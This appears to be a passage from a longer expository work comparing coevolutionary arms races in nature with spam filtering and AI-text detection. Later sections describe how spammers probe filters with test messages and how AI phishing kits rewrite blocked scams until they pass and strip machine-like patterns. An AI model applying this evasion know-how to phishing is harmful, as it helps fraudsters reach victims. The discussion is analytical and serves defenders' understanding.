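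Feeney and colleagues discuss why reed warblers check eggs while fairy-wrens check chicks. Under one hypothesis, strategy blocking, a good defence at one stage leaves so few parasites for the next that a second defence would benefit the host too little to evolve. Warblers that remove most foreign eggs would gain little from inspecting chicks. In 2011, Kilner and Langmore proposed an opposite effect, in which one defence makes another easier to evolve. A bird that can recognise an adult cuckoo may more easily evolve the ability to recognise its egg. Feeney and colleagues consider both ideas plausible but hard to demonstrate. If blocking is common, a host that lacks a defence is not necessarily losing the arms race.

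### Hosts that accept cuckoos, and cuckoos that move on

Many hosts accept foreign eggs, and they may do so for several reasons:

- Some birds are physically unable to remove the egg or to tell it from their own.
- Some parasites retaliate against hosts that reject their eggs, so acceptance can be the cheaper choice.
- Some hosts rarely meet a parasite or have only recently come into contact with one.

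Acceptance is therefore weak evidence of which side has won. Feeney and colleagues also mention evidence that hosting a parasite sometimes benefits the host, which could eventually turn the conflict into cooperation.

Other hosts may have won outright. Many species that no cuckoo uses today still reject foreign eggs. In a 2014 study that Feeney and colleagues discuss, Soler takes this as a sign that cuckoos repeatedly abandon well-defended hosts for species with weaker defences. In Soler's view, the lasting coexistence that biologists often describe may be only an unstable stage on the way to switching or extinction. The evidence is indirect, because Soler infers past contests from the birds' present behaviour. But some indigobirds, a group of African brood parasites, have recently colonised new hosts, so switching does happen.

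When a host defeats its parasite in this way, the parasite moves to another species. Fraudsters can switch too, and more easily, by trying text messages or phone calls when email filters stop them.

### Newts and garter snakes: one side escapes

Newts of the genus *Taricha*, in western North America, carry tetrodotoxin in their skin. The poison blocks sodium channels, the pores that nerves and muscles need to work. One newt from the most toxic populations can carry enough to kill 10 to 20 people. Common garter snakes eat these newts, and some snake populations have evolved altered sodium channels that the poison blocks less easily. Neither animal is deceiving the other, but the case is useful because biologists can measure both sides on the same scale and compare them in many places.

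Hanifin, Brodie and Brodie (2008), in *Phenotypic Mismatches Reveal Escape from Arms-Race Coevolution*, compared newts' toxin with snakes' resistance to it at 28 places between British Columbia and southern California. They measured the toxin in 383 newts and used earlier tests of how much a dose of toxin slowed the crawling of 2,449 snakes. From these, they estimated how fast an average snake in each place would crawl after eating a local newt.

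A place counted as matched if the snake kept between 15% and 85% of its normal speed. In matched places, more toxic newts are more likely to survive and more resistant snakes do better, so each species can still drive the other's evolution. Above 85%, the snakes are unaffected and every captured newt dies. Below 15%, the snakes are helpless or dead and the newts escape.

They also calculated how far each place was from an even contest:

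*d* = (log *S* − log *N*) / √2

Here *S* is the dose that halves the speed of the local snakes and *N* is the toxin in an average local newt, both in milligrams. The researchers added a tiny constant to each to include newts with no measurable toxin. At *d* = 0, an average newt would halve an average snake's speed. The researchers counted places with *d* above 0.6 as mismatched. Halving a snake's speed there took at least seven times the toxin in an average newt.

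| Number of places | Newts | Snakes | Likely history |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | From low to very high toxin | Roughly matched to the newts | The race may still be running |
| 6 | Little or no toxin | Close to the resistance of their ancestors | The race probably never began |
| 4 | Moderate to high toxin | The most resistant known | The snakes escaped |

The snakes were ahead in all ten mismatched places, and the researchers found no place where the newts were too toxic for local snakes to eat. The life-dinner principle, which holds that prey out-evolve predators because they have more to lose, predicts the opposite. Hanifin and colleagues think the snakes got ahead because a few genetic changes can produce a large jump in resistance. In at least one of the four places where snakes escaped, the researchers traced the extreme resistance to a single change in the sodium channel protein.

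After such a jump, a slightly more toxic newt dies just like the others, so natural selection no longer favours small increases in toxin. The race stops, but the snakes go on eating newts. Toxin levels could rise again through mutation, or if more toxic newts moved in from elsewhere.

Hague, Stokes and colleagues (2020), in *The geographic mosaic of arms race coevolution*, re-examined the contest at nine sites in Washington and Oregon, using 169 snakes and 138 newts. They found no complete mismatches, although the snakes were ahead on average at every site. This is compatible with the earlier study because all four places where snakes had escaped were in California. Hague and colleagues left California out because other toxic newts and resistant snakes live there and would confuse the comparison.

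Their genetic results complicate the idea of a two-sided race. Snake resistance followed local newt toxin levels, as expected if the snakes were adapting to their prey. Toxin levels mostly followed the genetic relationships among newt populations, which accounted for 81.5% of the variation between sites. Once the researchers allowed for this, snake resistance explained almost nothing more about how toxic the newts were. The snakes may be adapting to newts that are adapting much less to them, which can look just like an arms race on a map.

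Resistance to toxic prey has weakened garter snakes' muscles. In *Coevolution with toxic prey produces functional trade-offs in sodium channels*, del Carlo, Reimche and colleagues (2023) copied the resistance mutations of two garter snake species into a rat sodium channel. The altered channels produced 30% and 50% less electrical current than the normal one. They also tested muscle from the snakes. Resistant muscle could withstand up to 100 times as much toxin, but its twitches were three times weaker in one species and five times weaker in the other.

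### The three kinds of Red Queen dynamics

In 1973 the biologist Leigh Van Valen proposed that species must keep evolving just to survive, because their enemies keep evolving too. The idea is named after the Red Queen in Lewis Carroll's *Through the Looking-Glass*, who has to run to stay in the same place. In *Running with the Red Queen*, Brockhurst, Chapman and colleagues (2014) distinguish three forms of this continual evolution, using "exploiter" for the parasite or predator and "victim" for its host or prey.

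In the fluctuating form, a few genes determine each side's type, and an exploiter succeeds only if its type matches the victim's. Exploiters adapt to the most common victims, so rare victims do better and become common, and then exploiters catch up with them. Old types return, and neither side makes lasting progress.

In an escalatory arms race, the side with more of a trait wins, as when toxin is matched against resistance. Both sides escalate until one dies out, they reach an equilibrium, or the drawbacks of the traits stop them. Brockhurst and colleagues suggest that these drawbacks can also push both sides back down and start a new cycle, and cite the mismatched newts and snakes as a possible sign of this. Hanifin and colleagues had considered the same possibility and doubted it, because they found no mismatched places where the traits were at intermediate levels, as they should be in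 populations on their way down.

In the chase form, the exploiter again has to match the victim, but many genes are involved and the victim can change in many directions. Victims evolve away from the exploiter, which follows them. Crossbills are finches that eat pine seeds. Their bills match the cones of their local lodgepole pines, and both bills and cones vary from place to place.

| Form | Example in nature | Closest parallel in spam filtering |
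|---|---|---|
| Fluctuating | Freshwater snails and parasitic worms | Spammers return to old tricks, such as hidden text |
| Escalatory | Newts and garter snakes | Spammers buy more bandwidth to beat hourly blocklists |
| Chase | Crossbills and lodgepole pines | Spammers keep finding new ways to disguise words |

Spam has no genes, so its parallels with biology are in the pattern of change. Real contests also mix escalation and fluctuation. Brockhurst and colleagues describe laboratory bacteria and viruses that escalated for a long time, then began to fluctuate as resistance increasingly reduced the bacteria's fitness.

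Spam filtering seems to be mostly a mixture of fluctuation and chase, with the filter as the pursuer. The filter has to match the current pattern of spam, and spammers escape by changing that pattern. This fits the 2007 finding that newer spam was no harder to filter than old spam, although filters trained on old spam did badly against newer spam.

Impersonation reverses the roles, because the generator has to keep up with what it copies. A cuckoo's egg has to match the host's egg, and a fake message from a bank has to match the bank's real messages. Host birds can evolve eggs that look different from the forgery, for example with individual markings, but people do not usually change their voices or writing styles to stay ahead of a machine that imitates them. If the original does not change, a generator that keeps improving may eventually match it, and a detector that looks only at the content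 would then have little to tell them apart by.

### Where the comparison breaks down

Natural selection can only favour variants that already exist, so it cannot prepare a population for future threats, and a population without a useful mutation has to wait for one. This is partly why the newts that lost to the snakes are stuck. A security engineer whose method is failing can abandon it and build something unrelated. Engineers can also prepare for attacks that have not happened yet, as Google does when it expects scammers to change tactics during the holiday season. Fraudsters can also switch methods and plan ahead, and they can test a message against a filter before sending it to anyone else.

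Species also cannot copy each other's defences. Reed warblers will not acquire the fairy-wren's habit of abandoning cuckoo chicks, even if it would help them. Defences can spread within a species, since warblers learn mobbing from their neighbours and migrating animals carry genes to new populations. Engineers can copy defences from anyone, as network managers did when they shared the early blocklists. A provider that identifies a new kind of phishing can also protect all its users at once. Criminals spread their methods too, by renting out botnets and selling ready-made phishing attacks.

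Extinction would end a contest between species for good, since an extinct cuckoo race cannot come back, but spammers and fraudsters can return after a defeat, and so can their methods. Spam recovered within weeks of some of the closures of 2009, and hidden text returned after about twenty years. When one criminal group is arrested or one filter fails, other groups and filters continue to operate.

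Biologists also work with a biased sample. They can study a cuckoo and its host only if both survive and still meet, so contests that ended quickly are likely to be missing from the record. Soler's argument about host switching suggests how many such contests there may have been. The record of spam filtering begins in the 1990s and includes many failures on both sides, but it covers only one contest, which is not over.

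## How fast each side adapts

A spammer who finds a way past a filter can use it until the provider changes the filter. How much spam gets through depends partly on how often spammers find new tricks and how long providers take to stop each one.

As a simplified illustration, suppose a generator finds a new evasion every *T* days and the detector's operators need *d* days to block it. The generator then has a working evasion about *d*/*T* of the time.

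| Time between new evasions | Detector needs 7 days | Detector needs 1 day |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 23% | 3% |
| 10 days | 70% | 10% |
| 7 days | 100% | 14% |
| 1 day | 100% | 100% |

When *T* is no longer than *d*, the next evasion arrives by the time the operator closes the last one, so the generator always has one that works. If a new evasion appears every day and each takes seven days to close, seven work at any moment. Even if the operator halved the response time, at least one evasion would still work every day.

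The model assumes that evasions arrive at a steady pace. If they arrived at random, an average of *T* days apart, some would overlap, and the proportion would be 1 − e^(−*d*/*T*). That gives 21% instead of 23% for the first case, and 63% instead of 100% when *T* and *d* are equal.

It also assumes that the generator keeps looking for new evasions while the current one still works. Some spammers may start looking only when an evasion fails. If they then need *s* days to find another, *T* equals *d* + *s*, and they have a working evasion for *d*/(*d* + *s*) of the time. This is below 100% however quickly they search, so a spammer who wants to get through all the time has to prepare the next evasion before the current one fails.

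Time is a crude measure of damage because spammers choose when to send. Blocklists updated hourly, for example, did little against spammers with enough bandwidth to finish a mailing within the hour.

### Tests against past and future opponents

Biologists often expect parasites to adapt faster than their hosts. Parasites tend to have shorter generations, so natural selection can act on useful variants more often. Large populations also produce more mutations, and migration brings in variants from elsewhere.

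A time-shift experiment can test which side is ahead by testing one side against its opponent's past, present and future versions. Researchers can do this with any organism they can store and revive. It has worked well with bacteria and bacteriophages (phages), the viruses that infect them. Phages attach to molecules on the bacterium's surface, and bacteria can become resistant by changing or losing those molecules.

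The results can help to separate an escalating arms race from the fluctuating form of Red Queen dynamics, in which old types return.

| Type of contest | Hosts against past parasites | Hosts against future parasites |
|---|---|---|
| Escalating arms race | Resist all of them | Susceptible to all of them |
| Fluctuation | Resist those of the recent past, but older ones may infect them | May resist or not, depending on which types are common |

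*Understanding the ecology and evolution of host–parasite interactions across scales* describes a laboratory experiment in which researchers froze samples of bacteria and phages as the two evolved together. The bacteria were most resistant to the original phages and least resistant to phages from 15 bacterial generations in the future. Buckling and Rainey ran an experiment of this kind in 2002 on the bacterium *Pseudomonas fluorescens*, and their results fit the pattern of an escalating arms race. According to Dennehy (2012), in *What Can Phages Tell Us about Host-Pathogen Coevolution?*, the bacteria came to resist a wider range of phages over time, and the phages came to infect a wider range of bacteria.

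*Host-parasite coevolutionary arms races give way to fluctuating selection* (Hall and colleagues, 2011) reports a longer experiment with the same bacterium and phage, in which escalation gave way to fluctuation. Dennehy reports that resistance and infectivity levelled off at intermediate values. The populations had not run out of useful mutations, since some contained bacteria that resisted every phage or phages that infected every bacterium. Hall and colleagues think that broad resistance and broad infectivity eventually reduced fitness too much to keep increasing.

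Short experiments may therefore mislead. Dewald-Wang, Parr and colleagues (2022), in *Multiyear Time-Shift Study of Bacteria and Phage Dynamics in the Phyllosphere*, give this as a reason for extending their work on horse chestnut leaves. They collected leaves from the same eight trees in an English park each year from 2011 to 2014, then tested 3,072 bacterial samples against phages from the same tree in all four years.

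The bacteria tended to resist phages from earlier years better than phages from later years, as they would in an arms race. The phages did not do consistently better against bacteria from the past. An earlier study of the same trees over one season found a similar mismatch, with phages doing best against bacteria from about a month before. The two sides may therefore follow different patterns, which a test of only one side could miss. Only 5.3% of the bacteria were susceptible to any of the phages they met, so the comparison rests on a small number of infections.

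How fast one side adapts can also depend on whether its opponent is evolving. In *Antagonistic coevolution accelerates molecular evolution*, phages evolved much faster against evolving bacteria than against bacteria that the researchers kept the same. The genes involved in infection changed fastest.

### Why the faster side can still lose

According to *Bacteria–phage coevolution as a driver of ecological and evolutionary processes*, coevolution in many early phage experiments typically lasted only half a cycle to one and a half cycles. In one cycle, the bacteria evolve resistance and the phages then overcome it. Coevolution stopped when a resistant type of bacterium appeared that the phages could not evolve to infect.

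The biologists Lenski and Levin attributed this to the number of mutations that would help each side. Many mutations can make a bacterium resistant by removing or damaging the molecule the phage attaches to. The phage then has to gain the ability to attach to something new, which few mutations can provide.

Dennehy repeats their estimate for a small laboratory vessel that holds 15 million phages. Across that population, a suitable mutation would occur at a rate of 0.000016 per hour, or once in about 62,500 hours, which is more than seven years. Not every contest is this lopsided. In one experiment, ocean bacteria and a phage went through at least four cycles in six months.

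How fast a side adapts depends on how often it produces changes that work, not on how often it changes. Spammers seem to have the easier task, because they can reword or disguise a sales pitch in many ways that people can still read, while the filter needs a rule that catches the new version without blocking genuine mail.

A parasite is locally adapted if it does better on hosts from its own area than on hosts from elsewhere, which suggests that it is keeping up with the hosts it meets. *A synthesis of experimental work on parasite local adaptation* (Greischar and Koskella, 2007) combined 54 studies of 57 host–parasite pairs. Theory predicted that parasites would be better adapted if they moved around more, reproduced more often or did more harm. Studies reported local adaptation significantly more often when the parasite migrated more than its host.

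Hoeksema and Forde (2008), in *A meta-analysis of factors affecting local adaptation between interacting species*, also tested predictions about movement and generation time. Relative gene flow was the strongest predictor of local adaptation in the best-designed experiments, which tested hosts and parasites from each place against those from the other. Relative gene flow is how much one side's genes move between populations compared with the other's. Parasites were significantly adapted to local hosts only if they had more gene flow than the hosts. When the researchers added less complete experiments, no trait of the species explained a significant part of the variation.

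In these comparisons, the evidence that quick reproduction helps parasites adapt is therefore weaker than the theory suggests. The evidence that movement helps is stronger, probably because arriving parasites bring variants that the local population lacks. Criminals get a similar benefit when they buy ready-made phishing kits.

### The Red Queen and the Red King

Theorists have also asked which kinds of speed are an advantage. In *The Red Queen and King in finite populations*, Veller, Hayward and colleagues (2017) modelled a conflict as a game between two populations. The first has types A and B, and the second has types C and D. The first population scores when A meets C or B meets D, and the second scores otherwise. The losing side does better by switching type, so the lead keeps moving from one side to the other.

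Veller and colleagues varied four sources of speed one at a time: generation time, mutation rate, population size and the strength of natural selection, which also depends on what each side stands to lose. In the long run, the faster population was ahead more often, whichever of the four made it faster.

The mathematics is simple when mutations are rare and the populations have the same size *N* and the same strength of selection *w*. Let *r* be the rate at which new mutants appear in the first population divided by the rate in the second, and let *γ* = (1 + *w*)^(*N*−1). It follows from their solution that the first population is ahead for this share of the time:

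share = (1 + *γr*) / ((1 + *r*)(1 + *γ*))

If selection is so weak that *γ* is close to 1, the share of time a population is ahead is about half for any *r*. If selection is effective and *γ* is large, the share is close to *r*/(1 + *r*). A population that produces new mutants three times as fast as its opponent is then ahead 75% of the time, and one that produces them nine times as fast is ahead 90% of the time.

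This matches a spammer who looks for a new trick only after the old one fails. If the filter's operator takes *d* days to respond and the spammer takes *s*, then *r* is *d*/*s*, and the spammer is ahead for *d*/(*d* + *s*) of the time. The slower side is still ahead some of the time, but its share shrinks as the gap in speed grows.

Slowness can be an advantage in a different kind of relationship, mutualism, in which two species benefit from each other but may have conflicting interests in how the benefits are shared. In *The Red King Effect*, Bergstrom and Lachmann (2003) found that the species that evolves more slowly is likely to get the larger share.

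University of Washington's *In mutually beneficial relationship, slowest-evolving species gains upper hand* (2002) gives the example of ants that protect the caterpillars of lycaenid butterflies from parasites in return for sugary food the caterpillars produce. If some ants evolve to look for more food elsewhere, the caterpillars come under pressure to offer more. If the ants are slow to leave, they eventually evolve to accept less. A species that evolves quickly gives in to such pressure sooner.

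The underlying game has the following payoffs, with the first species' payoff given first.

| | Second species gives way | Second species insists |
|---|---|---|
| **First species insists** | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **First species gives way** | *k*, *k* | 1, 2 |

Each species benefits when the other gives way, but does better by giving way itself than when both insist. Slow evolution works as a commitment to insist. The faster species adapts by giving way, and the slower species then gains nothing by changing.

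In Bergstrom and Lachmann's model, the slower species has the advantage if *k* is above 1, so that both species do fairly well when both give way. If *k* is below 1, the faster species has the advantage. Veller and colleagues found that these results can reverse over longer periods, when rare mutations move the pair from one settlement to the other. In their long-run results, generation time and mutation rate made no difference. A slower species could gain in some cases, but only if it was slow because of weaker selection or a smaller population.

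The Red King effect, which favors the slower side, does not help a slow spam filter. It needs a settlement that both sides prefer to having none, and no such settlement exists between a bank's customer and a fraudster. If the filter does not change, the fraudster keeps using the same trick. Mail providers and legitimate senders both want the mail to arrive, so they are more like the ants and caterpillars. A large provider that is slow to change its rules may well make the senders adjust.

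### Antibodies and influenza

Humans take decades to reproduce, while many of the germs that infect them take less than a day. According to *Host-Pathogen Coevolution and the Emergence of Broadly Neutralizing Antibodies in Chronic Infections*, pathogens have the potential to evolve about 10,000 times faster than people. Vertebrates survive this disadvantage partly because some of their own cells evolve during an infection.

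B cells carry receptors that bind to foreign molecules, and they can develop into cells that release antibodies. The body assembles the receptors by shuffling and altering gene segments, which could produce around 10¹⁸ different versions. A person has only about 10¹⁰ B cells, so most possible versions do not exist in any one body. During an infection, B cells gather in clusters called germinal centres, and a cycle begins:

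1. The cells divide and mutate the part of their genes that shapes the receptor. The mutation rate is about one in a thousand per letter of DNA per division, over a stretch of 1,000 to 2,000 letters. That is one or two changes per division, and the rate is 10,000 to 100,000 times the usual one for inherited genes.
2. The mutated cells compete for survival signals from other immune cells. Those whose receptors bind better to the germ are more likely to survive.
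3. The survivors multiply and go through the process again.

Zhang and Shakhnovich (2010), in *Optimality of Mutation and Selection in Germinal Centers*, put the typical improvement in binding at about 100-fold. They also use their model to explain why the mutation rate is not higher. Most mutations that have an effect are harmful, so cells that mutate too fast lose good receptors before selection can preserve them.

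The timing of mutation also matters. Some successful B cells divide several times in a row without any test of how well they bind, so mutations that weaken binding could build up. *Transient silencing of hypermutation preserves B cell affinity during clonal bursting*, which combines mouse experiments with a mathematical model, found that B cells strongly suppress mutation during these bursts. Many of the new cells are therefore exact copies of a cell that had already passed the test. Filters retrained only on the latest spam can similarly lose what already worked and get worse at catching older spam.

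The immune system can fall behind influenza. The virus changes as it spreads from person to person, so antibodies that fit last winter's strain may fit the next one badly. The immune system can respond to the new strain during an infection, but by then the person is ill and may have infected others. Each person also has to produce the response separately.

Vaccines let people prepare in advance, but manufacturers need about six months to produce the doses after health authorities choose the strains. If the virus changes in the meantime, the vaccine may protect poorly, as it did in the northern winter of 2014–15. In the model above, *d* is a few weeks at most for one person's immune system but about half a year for the vaccine.

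### Filters against the spam of other years

Hotmail's volunteers labelled messages every day, so its engineers quickly learned what new spam looked like. Faster learning methods also shortened the response time. By 2007 the engineers could train a new filter from scratch in about an hour, even on more than a million messages.

Computing was therefore probably a small part of the delay. The engineers still had to receive enough examples of a new trick, get them labeled and check that the new filter did not block good mail. Spammers had adapted to some of Hotmail's new techniques within a week. If Hotmail took a day to block each new trick and spammers took a week to replace it, spammers who waited for each trick to fail before developing the next would have a working one for one day in eight. The one day is a guess, because Hotmail never published its response times.

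In *Exploring the Spam Arms Race to Characterize Spam Evolution*, Guerra, Guedes and colleagues (2010) ran what amounts to a time-shift experiment on spam. They tested six releases of the open-source filter SpamAssassin, dating from 2002 to 2009, on 2.2 million spam messages that trap accounts had received between 1998 and 2010. They used only the rules that examine a message itself, because old copies of outside sources such as blocklists were not always available.

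The releases show how quickly the developers decided that rules were out of date.

| Release | Number of rules | Rules dropped since the previous release |
|---|---|---|
| October 2002 | 655 | |
| July 2003 | 591 | 347 of 655 (53%) |
| June 2004 | 463 | 315 of 591 (53%) |
| June 2005 | 500 | 122 of 463 (26%) |
| January 2007 | 636 | 231 of 500 (46%) |
| June 2009 | 475 | 253 of 636 (40%) |

Guerra and colleagues counted how many of the rules introduced in each release matched the average spam message from each period. For every release except the newest, the number fell after the release date. The newest had been out for less than a year, which gave spammers little time to react.

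In a second comparison, the researchers checked which release of the filter matched the most rules in each message. Apart from the 2002 release, which had no predecessor in the test, each release did best on spam from the year before it came out. The January 2007 release matched the most rules in more than 65% of spam from 2006 but in less than 30% of spam from 2007. Its developers had built it from spam they had already received, and much of that spam was disappearing by the time people could install the release.

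Some tricks nearly vanished once the filter had a rule for them, and others spread:

- Faked identification numbers in the style of Microsoft Outlook fell from 23% of spam to 1%.
- Subject lines written entirely in capitals fell from 13% to 1%.
- Subject lines with illegal characters rose from 1% to 5%.

In 2010 the newest filter release was the best match for 60% of spam, so an older one was better for much of the rest. The 2007 release's share was rising again, and Guerra and colleagues suggest that spammers had returned to tricks that the newest release handled badly. They attribute the mixture of old and new tricks to the number of spammers, some of whom still used old software or believed that old tricks worked. They suggest combining old and new filters so that a filter aimed at the latest spam does not let older kinds back in.

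This looks like a mixture of escalation and fluctuation, as in the longer phage experiment. However, the test included no genuine mail, so it cannot show whether newer releases made more false positives. The fall after each release is what we would expect if spammers were reacting, but it does not prove that they were. Developers write rules for current spam, so a rule will also match less over time if spam changes for unrelated reasons, such as a switch to new products.

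There is also evidence that spam changes less than it appears to. Guerra and colleagues cite a 2004 analysis in which Sullivan applied SpamAssassin's rules to 2,500 spam messages. About 70% of the variation between messages came from differences that stayed stable over time, and only 16% came from differences that changed. Sullivan called the volatility of spam a myth. This may explain how a filter can lose half its rules in a year and still catch much of the spam.

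### AI-text detectors and new models

The generators that AI-text detectors face improve even if fraudsters do nothing, because AI companies release new models every few months for their ordinary customers. Fraudsters can use many of these models as soon as they come out. This resembles gene flow, since the new variants come from outside the contest.

An existing detector may still work on text from a new model. In the tests in *DACTYL* (Thorat and Caines, 2025), the best detector scored 0.95 on text from models absent from its training, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The next best scored 0.74. A new model would often open no gap for the best detector, so *T* could be much longer than the time between releases.

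Makers of AI-text detectors can also get labeled training data more easily than makers of spam filters. Hotmail needed volunteers to say which messages were spam, but a detector maker can generate thousands of texts with a new model on the day it is released and know that AI wrote all of them. This does not work for a model that a criminal has altered and kept private.

Some researchers think the race is pointless because people can adjust their generators to avoid each new detector. Thorat and Caines accept that this cycle may continue. They compare it with the detection of automated social media accounts, a contest that has run since 2010 and that researchers have not abandoned. In their view, a detector only has to work for a reasonable time, and its makers should keep trying to find its weaknesses before attackers do.

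They cite Pangram Labs, a company that finds texts that confuse its detector and retrains the detector on them. Pangram's detector did much better than the other ready-made ones on their new collection of deliberately difficult texts. This result fits the idea that continual retraining helps, but the companies' detectors differ in other ways too, so retraining may not explain the whole gap.

The way a detector is trained can affect how soon it needs replacing. Thorat and Caines trained detectors on the same texts with two methods. One method rewards the detector for labelling each text correctly, and the other for scoring AI texts above human ones. Both detectors did well on student essays like those in the training data, so testing only on such essays would not have revealed the first one's failure elsewhere. On essays from other collections, it wrongly flagged at least 91% of the human-written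 ones. The second detector could flag as few as 0.7% while still catching 84% of the AI-written ones.

Two annual research competitions, PAN and ELOQUENT, set up a small arms race in 2024. ELOQUENT's entrants produce texts meant to pass as human, and PAN's entrants build detectors to catch them. The teams and the test texts change from year to year, so a higher score could mean the detectors have improved or the texts have become easier to detect. Running each year's detectors on every year's texts, as Guerra and colleagues did with spam, would help distinguish these explanations.

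## What each side can learn about the other

Spammers can open accounts at a large email service like anyone else. By 2007, spammers who targeted Hotmail might send test messages to their own accounts until they understood how to beat its filter, and only then start a bulk mailing. Some also watched these accounts during the mailing so that they could change the message if copies stopped arriving. Hotmail's engineers could test a new filter only on spam that had already arrived, not on what spammers would try next.

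### Free feedback and decoy accounts

Plice, Pavlov and Melville thought that public filters revealed too much to spammers. Providers spend heavily to learn how to recognise spam, but spammers can see for free which of their messages a filter diverts and which of their servers are on a blocklist. *Toward an Information-Compatible Anti-Spam Strategy* compares this to NATO letting the Warsaw Pact log in to American military computers to find out which codes NATO had broken.

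They proposed that defenders keep accurate information away from spammers and let false information reach them easily. Email violates the first principle in small ways as well as large ones. For example, mail servers drop some connections when the address is invalid. This convention makes email more convenient, but spammers' software uses the dropped connections to remove invalid addresses from mailing lists.

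Keeping addresses private can also help some spammers, because those who find inboxes that few others know about face less competition. Models predict that the average inbox would attract less spam if every address were public.

One proposal for giving spammers bad information is for internet providers to run large numbers of automated email accounts that look like real people's, much like the phantom army that General Patton commanded in England during the Second World War. Spammers would waste effort on these decoys. The decoys could also reply to spam, so spammers would have to work out which replies were real.

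The decoys would do the most damage to spammers who have to work on each reply. Suppose that 100 people reply to a spammer and spend $15 each, and that each reply costs the spammer $2 to handle. The spammer makes $1,300. If 900 decoys also reply, the spammer still takes in $1,500 but spends $2,000, and so loses $500. Only one reply in ten is now real, so the spammer has the base-rate problem that usually arises in filtering.

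Plice, Pavlov and Melville proposed this but did not test it. A language model can write convincing replies for the decoys, but the spammer can also use a chatbot to handle replies. If that cut the spammer's cost per reply to 10 cents, the same 900 decoys would leave the spammer a profit of $1,400.

### Filtering as a game

*Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) describes spam filtering as a game between two players, Classifier and Adversary. Classifier chooses which features of a message to examine and which rule to use to label messages as malicious or innocent. Adversary can change malicious messages, but not innocent ones, before Classifier examines them.

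| Event | Classifier's payoff | Adversary's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier flags a malicious message | Gain | Loss |
| Classifier lets a malicious message through | Loss | Gain |
| Classifier flags an innocent message | Loss | None |
| Classifier lets an innocent message through | Gain | None |
| Classifier examines a feature | Cost | None |
| Adversary changes a feature | None | Cost |

The cost of changing a message includes the harm to its sales pitch, since a spammer gains nothing from a message that gets through but no longer sells the product. If *x* is the original message and *A*(*x*) is the version that Adversary sends, Adversary tries to maximise the average of

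value of Classifier's verdict on *A*(*x*) − cost of changing *x* into *A*(*x*)

A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies from which neither player can gain by changing strategy alone. Dalvi and colleagues prove that a simplified version of the game always has one. In this version, each change to a message either carries a penalty of one unit or is impossible. Finding the equilibrium requires the exact probability of every message, which real spammers and providers do not know. In the full game, the number of strategies also becomes unmanageable. Five yes-or-no features allow 32 messages, and there are more than 4 billion ways to sort 32 messages into malicious and innocent.

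They therefore study a shorter exchange. Classifier starts with a naive Bayes filter trained on mail not altered to fool it. Adversary finds the cheapest changes that would get each blocked message through, and makes them only if they cost less than getting through is worth. Classifier then replies with the best filter against those changes.

The earlier naive Bayes example shows how the cost of disguising a message matters. Suppose the filter blocks any message that is more likely than not to be spam. To get through, a message with 10 to 1 odds of being spam needs only one added word like "agenda", which divides the odds by 20. A message with odds of 10,000 to 1 needs four such words. If each added word costs the spammer 1 unit and getting through earns 3, the spammer gains by disguising the first message but loses by disguising the second. A filter can therefore succeed against messages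 that spammers know how to disguise, as long as the disguise costs more than it earns.

In tests on spam, a filter that took the spammer's best reply into account could do much better than an ordinary one. Dalvi and colleagues also explain that methods designed for data that changes over time do not solve the problem, because they do not account for spam changing in response to the filter.

Their results depend on strong assumptions. Each player knows all of the other's costs and payoffs, and Adversary also knows exactly how the first filter works. Adversary assumes that Classifier does not expect tampering. Adversary gains nothing when innocent messages are flagged, so the game leaves out attackers who want a filter to block good mail until its users turn it off.

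### How many tests a spammer needs

In *Adversarial Learning* (2005), Lowd and Meek consider it unrealistic for a spammer to know the filter perfectly. Their spammer starts with one message that the filter blocks and one that it lets through, and can submit any other message to learn whether it passes. The spammer's aim is to find the passing message closest to the ideal sales pitch, which doesn't require learning the whole filter.

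Whether a spammer can run enough tests depends on how fast the number needed grows with the number of features. The search may be feasible if that number grows polynomially, for example with the square of the number of features, but it soon becomes impractical if the growth is exponential. Thirty yes-or-no features allow more than a billion different messages.

| Kind of filter | Result for the spammer |
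|---|---|
| Blocks a message only if it has one particular combination of yes-or-no features | Can identify the combination with one test per feature |
| Adds up weighted features that can take any numerical value | Can get as close to the cheapest passing message as desired, with a polynomial number of tests |
| Adds up weighted yes-or-no features, where every change costs the same | Can find a passing message at no more than twice the lowest cost, with a polynomial number of tests |
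| Uses any rule at all on yes-or-no features | May need an exponential number of tests |

Many spam filters at the time, including those based on naive Bayes, added up weighted features. Lowd and Meek prove that if the best disguise for a message against such a filter requires five changes, a spammer can find one that requires ten or fewer. They also prove that even deciding whether a given feature matters to the filter can be extremely hard, but a spammer can beat the filter without knowing this.

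One example of a filter that resists testing lets only two messages pass. A spammer who knows one of them can find the other only by a lucky guess or by trying an exponential number of messages. A list of approved senders protects an inbox in a similar way, but it also blocks genuine mail from strangers.

Lowd and Meek found their methods effective on real spam-filtering data. But their theorems assume that the spammer can construct a message with any combination of features, that the filter returns its true verdict on every test, and that the filter stays the same during the search. The results for weighted sums do not cover the neural networks that large providers now use, and a polynomial number of tests can still be very large.

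### Phishing kits that test their own messages

Criminals no longer have to run such tests by hand. *SpamGPT*, by the security company Varonis, describes a kit that the company found in 2025. The kit sends test emails to accounts that its user controls and checks whether they land in the inbox or the spam folder. The user can then adjust the text or switch servers before starting the full campaign. According to Abnormal AI, which sells email security, another kit called InboxPrime AI checks drafts for features that commonly trigger spam filters and varies the text so that no two recipients get the same message.

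In November 2026 Varonis described TheMailer, a kit that tests scam emails against spam filters and automatically rewrites the blocked ones until they reach the inbox. It also removes patterns that make text look machine-written. According to Udinmwen's *New AI phishing engine plugs into six chatbots to rewrite blocked scams* (2026), the kit costs $6,000 and runs on the buyer's own computers.

In Lowd and Meek's terms, the kit automates the tests and the search for a passing message. If every new attempt had the 9.4% chance of success that Josten and Weis found in their test with full headers, a spammer would need about 11 attempts on average, costing less than 2 cents in rewording. This estimate is probably too low, because a filter may block some messages for their links or senders, however they are worded.

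A message that passes the kit's tests may still be blocked later. The victim's employer may use a different filter from the one on the test account, and a server that looked harmless during a few tests may look suspicious after sending 100,000 emails.

Criminals also appear to be using AI to make every message different. In June 2026 the security company Huntress reported that device-code phishing, in which a criminal tricks the victim into approving a sign-in on the criminal's device, rose 1,380% from the second half of 2025 to the first four months of 2026. Axios' *Phishing enters automation era* (2026) reports that no two messages were identical across hundreds of incidents.

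### What providers can see, hide and falsify

A spammer sees the results from a few test accounts, while a large provider sees mail to hundreds of millions of users. A message that looks ordinary in one inbox can look suspicious when a thousand other people receive something similar on the same morning.

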